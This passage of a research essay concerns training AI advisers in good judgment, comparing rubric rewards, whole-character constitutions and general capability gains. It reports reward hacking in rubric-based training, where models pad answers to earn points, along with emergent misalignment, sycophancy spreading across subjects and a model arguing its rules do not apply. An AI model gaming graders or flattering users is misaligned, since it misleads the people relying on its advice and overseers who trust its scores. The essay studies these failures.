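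Piran also plans to test whether the profile predicts good decisions beyond general capability, a question he leaves open. The test needs many independent families of models, because models built on the same base are likely to share strengths and weaknesses, and collecting more answers from them would not help. In a simplified simulation, the test detected a moderate improvement 51% of the time with eight families and 74% with twelve. He would also compare the minimum with the plain mean as a predictor, a kind of comparison nobody has made for the Short Phronesis Measure.

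### Rewarding a list of criteria

Piran warns that his measures would be subject to Goodhart's law if they were used for training. Before anyone trains on a measure, good answers tend to score well because whatever makes them good also satisfies the criteria. But training rewards any answer that scores well, including answers that satisfy the criteria without being good.

Developers run this risk when they use rubrics in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Since advice has no answer key, an AI judge checks each answer against the rubric, as in MoReBench, and the usual reward is

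reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets / total weight of all the criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a rubric has two of each. An answer that misses one essential criterion but meets all the others earns 3.0 out of 4.0. An answer that meets only the two essential criteria and one important one earns 2.7. The first answer gets the higher reward, just as system X gets the higher mean.

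Their results still support breaking quality into criteria. A small model trained on rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, than one trained on a judge's mark out of ten. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so some of the gain may come from the shared format, but the model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions also rose by up to 7%. The best results came from having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall rating. Applying the same general criteria to every question worked worse than writing a rubric for each question, because the general criteria left out what particular questions required. Calibration, intellectual humility and good deliberation are also general criteria.

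Rubric scores can also rise while answers get worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate judge. Three stronger models then compared its answers from before and after training. They preferred the later answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the earlier ones on 78.4% when they didn't. The later answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

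Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because it is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less accurate judges added another problem. During training, the share of newly earned medical points that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the better one.

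### Changing only how the criteria combine

If rubrics fail because they leave things out, developers could write better ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation by keeping the criteria the same and changing how training combines them. The model was Qwen3-4B and the subject was again medicine. In the table, "coverage" is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training, and "appropriateness" is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training.

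| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, with other weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Criteria added up, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, each all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating from a judge with the full list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When the criteria are added up, a reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about whether to go to hospital, and it is far easier to produce. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters. It failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

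Grouping changes how much each criterion adds to the score. Suppose a group has three criteria and success on each is independent of the others. If the model already meets two of them 90% of the time each, learning to meet the third adds 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the group's weight to the expected score. If it meets those two only 20% of the time each, learning the third adds 4%. Easy points therefore no longer make up for a missing decision in the same group, though easy points in other groups still do.

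Changing how the criteria were combined recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness, so the way they were combined explains part of the damage. Even the best version in the table was well below the untrained model in appropriateness, though the untrained model's cautious answers met few of the detailed criteria. The judges were AI systems and the models were small. The effect also depended on the subject, and training on added-up criteria improved writing.

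A pure bottleneck is hard to use in training. When the researchers put every criterion into a single group, all the answers got the same reward in about two thirds of the batches, so the model had nothing to learn from them. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) also notes that reducing each judgment to pass or fail creates many ties. Under a minimum score, Y would earn nothing for improving any of its five components except the lowest.

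Other remedies do not change how the scores are summed. *Rubric Dropout*, as *RubricArmor* (2026) describes it, removes some criteria at random at each training step so that the model does not keep training on the same list. This is a faster version of Forethought's suggestion that testers change their tests from time to time. *RubricArmor* itself repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

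### Whether traits train separately

A developer who rewards calibration, humility and deliberation one at a time assumes that each can improve without changing the others much. Experiments with narrow training give reasons to doubt this. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in many unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that others have reproduced the effect with other data, including bad medical advice, and that even training on outdated names for birds can shift the identity a model takes on. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the shifts are broad but uneven.

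The effect depends on what the training data imply about their author. When Betley's group presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity already present before training. Blocking this pattern during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model produced misalignment. So a narrow lesson can change which character the model plays. Some researchers think these experiments exaggerate the danger, because ordinary training mixes narrow lessons with a great deal of harmless data.

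Training a model on good traits can also have side effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite one study that found training for warmth made models more sycophantic and much less accurate, and another that found training on various beneficial values made them more validating. They also cite a study that found training on positive traits improved behaviour broadly. The side effects therefore need to be measured for each trait.

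Their own experiment did this on a large scale. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, trained copies of four open models on one value at a time, and tested each copy on all 66. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the model's internal activity when it applied each value predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.45 against a maximum of about 0.89 for any such method. A developer therefore can't tell from the names "humility" and "calibration" whether training one will help or harm the other.

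Liu and colleagues then trained copies of one model, each on a set of six values. Copies kept to their values better under adversarial prompts when the model represented the six in similar ways (a correlation of 0.43). This suggests choosing values that a model represents in similar ways, but an adviser also has to combine conflicting traits, such as firmness and openness to correction. Ma and colleagues had already found that training small models to be firm often made them worse at learning from evidence.

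Traits also spread from one subject to another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give either unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured how often they did so elsewhere. The two rates followed

z(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × z(rate in the training subject)

where z is the same normal-curve conversion as in the formula for d′. For sycophancy, α was near 0 and β near 1, so a model that learned to flatter people in legal advice flattered them about as often in advice on money. Unsafe advice spread less. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved models along the line without changing its slope, but training only the last few layers made unsafe advice spread less. If calibration or humility spread as easily as sycophancy, developers could teach them in subjects where answers are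 easy to check. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only bad habits, so this remains a hope.

Developers can sometimes train a model to learn one trait without another that appears in the same data. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a model trained on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters learned both habits. When the training prompt told it to write in Spanish, it mostly carried only the capitals into later use, presumably because the prompt already explained the Spanish. Researchers can name a language in a prompt more easily than they can name all the other traits a model picks up when it is trained to be humble.

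### Training judgment as a whole

Developers can instead describe or demonstrate the whole character they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2026 constitution on rules and judgment. Clear rules are predictable and easy to check, but they "fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly". The constitution favours cultivating judgment, which can adapt to new situations. A particularist would also favour judgment, but the constitution's argument does not depend on particularism, and the document also contains firm prohibitions.

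In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained one model on the single principle that it should do what is good for humanity, and others on more detailed lists of principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the general principle worked surprisingly well, and the model trained on it detected harm better than one trained on human feedback. The detailed lists gave finer control over the behaviours they named. Developers therefore seem to get some of the behaviour they want from the model's existing idea of what is good for people, without breaking that behaviour into parts.

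AI Impacts summarises Leong's survey of four ways to train wise advisers. Developers could train a model to imitate people they consider wise, or optimise it directly using human demonstrations and feedback. They could also try to work out what wisdom is and build a system on those principles, or show decision-makers many wise sayings and anecdotes and hope that something helps. Leong originally argued for imitation. Nguyen, one of the judges, was not convinced that imitation was best and found the overview more useful than the argument for it.

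In the medical experiments, training Qwen3-4B to imitate example answers raised its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 66.3, far higher than any of the rubric rewards did. But it also lowered the model's accuracy on a medical exam and on graduate-level science questions.

A whole character may not survive later training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model on a short constitution, then rewarded it for breaking some of the rules. The model kept parts of its character but learned the rewarded behaviour nearly as easily as a model without the constitution, and more often argued that its rules did not apply. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference, although the paper cites an earlier study by Li and colleagues in which explaining the values behind rules helped. The only substantive reason tried was that the rules served American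 interests, so better reasons might still work.

Johnson and colleagues propose two methods that fall between training the parts and training the whole. Ordinary training scores a model's output, so the model can please a judge by imitating wise decisions without using wise strategies. In the first method, developers would train a model to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, such as humility, and then train it to carry out that strategy. In the second, the model would state its strategy along with its answer and be rewarded only when both were right.

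The two steps happen in sequence, and the studies of part-task training in people found no harm in splitting a task that way. Rewarding only the right combination also prevents a good strategy from making up for a bad answer. A model could still learn to name the approved strategy while doing something else, since written reasoning often omits what decided the answer. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that no amount of training may be enough without changes to how the models work.

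### Waiting for capability to bring judgment

Developers might not need to train judgment at all if philosophical competence comes "by default" with superintelligence. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, considers this possibility. Evolution did not reward people for having true beliefs about ethics, but it gave them a general ability to reason, which they then applied to ethics. A sufficiently general AI system might develop in the same way. Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that AI could in principle find the right answers to important moral questions, but is undecided about whether this would happen by default. Careful reasoning may only make beliefs consistent with each other, so a system that starts from the wrong intuitions could end up with beliefs that are consistent but false.

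Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman may be the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would find out which system did best on questions with checkable answers, then ask it questions whose answers nobody can check. The plan fails if the two kinds of question call for different ways of reasoning. For example, a system that learns to forecast share prices well may learn little from that about how to weigh loyalty against honesty.

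The writer Wei Dai worries that this gap is already opening. AI is speeding up fields where feedback is quick and easy to get, such as maths and coding, and possibly the manipulation of people, while philosophy and long-term strategy lag behind. Dai expects developers to extend training with checkable rewards wherever they can, which would widen the gap. On this view, waiting would produce systems that are much better at carrying out plans than at choosing them. Rubrics are meant to provide quick, easy feedback in the fields that lack it, and the medical results suggest that a model can exploit it.

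Evidence about current models is mixed. General models have become better at ignoring irrelevant facts without any known training for that purpose. But MoReBench scores had little relation to capability, and Epoch AI's trial showed a clear difference between two models with similar benchmark results.

### The comparison nobody seems to have run

Existing experiments each compare variations within one route. The medical studies compare ways of using a rubric, and Khursheed and colleagues compare versions of a constitution. None compares the three routes using the same starting model.

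Researchers could compare these methods directly by training several copies of one model with the same amount of computing. One copy would train on separate rewards for calibration, intellectual humility and good deliberation. Another would train on a constitution and examples of good judgment as a whole. A third would get only more training in general skills such as maths, science and coding, and a fourth could use the two-step method. Each copy would then advise on new cases, and experienced people would judge the advice as a whole without knowing which copy wrote it.

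If the copy with separate rewards gave the best advice, the proxy claim would have passed its hardest test, because the scores would still track good judgment after a developer had trained on them. If it beat the others only on its own three measures, Goodhart's law would be the likely explanation. If the third copy did just as well, developers would have little reason to train the parts at all. The experiment would need large models, because the third route is a claim about what happens as general capability grows and may not apply to small models.
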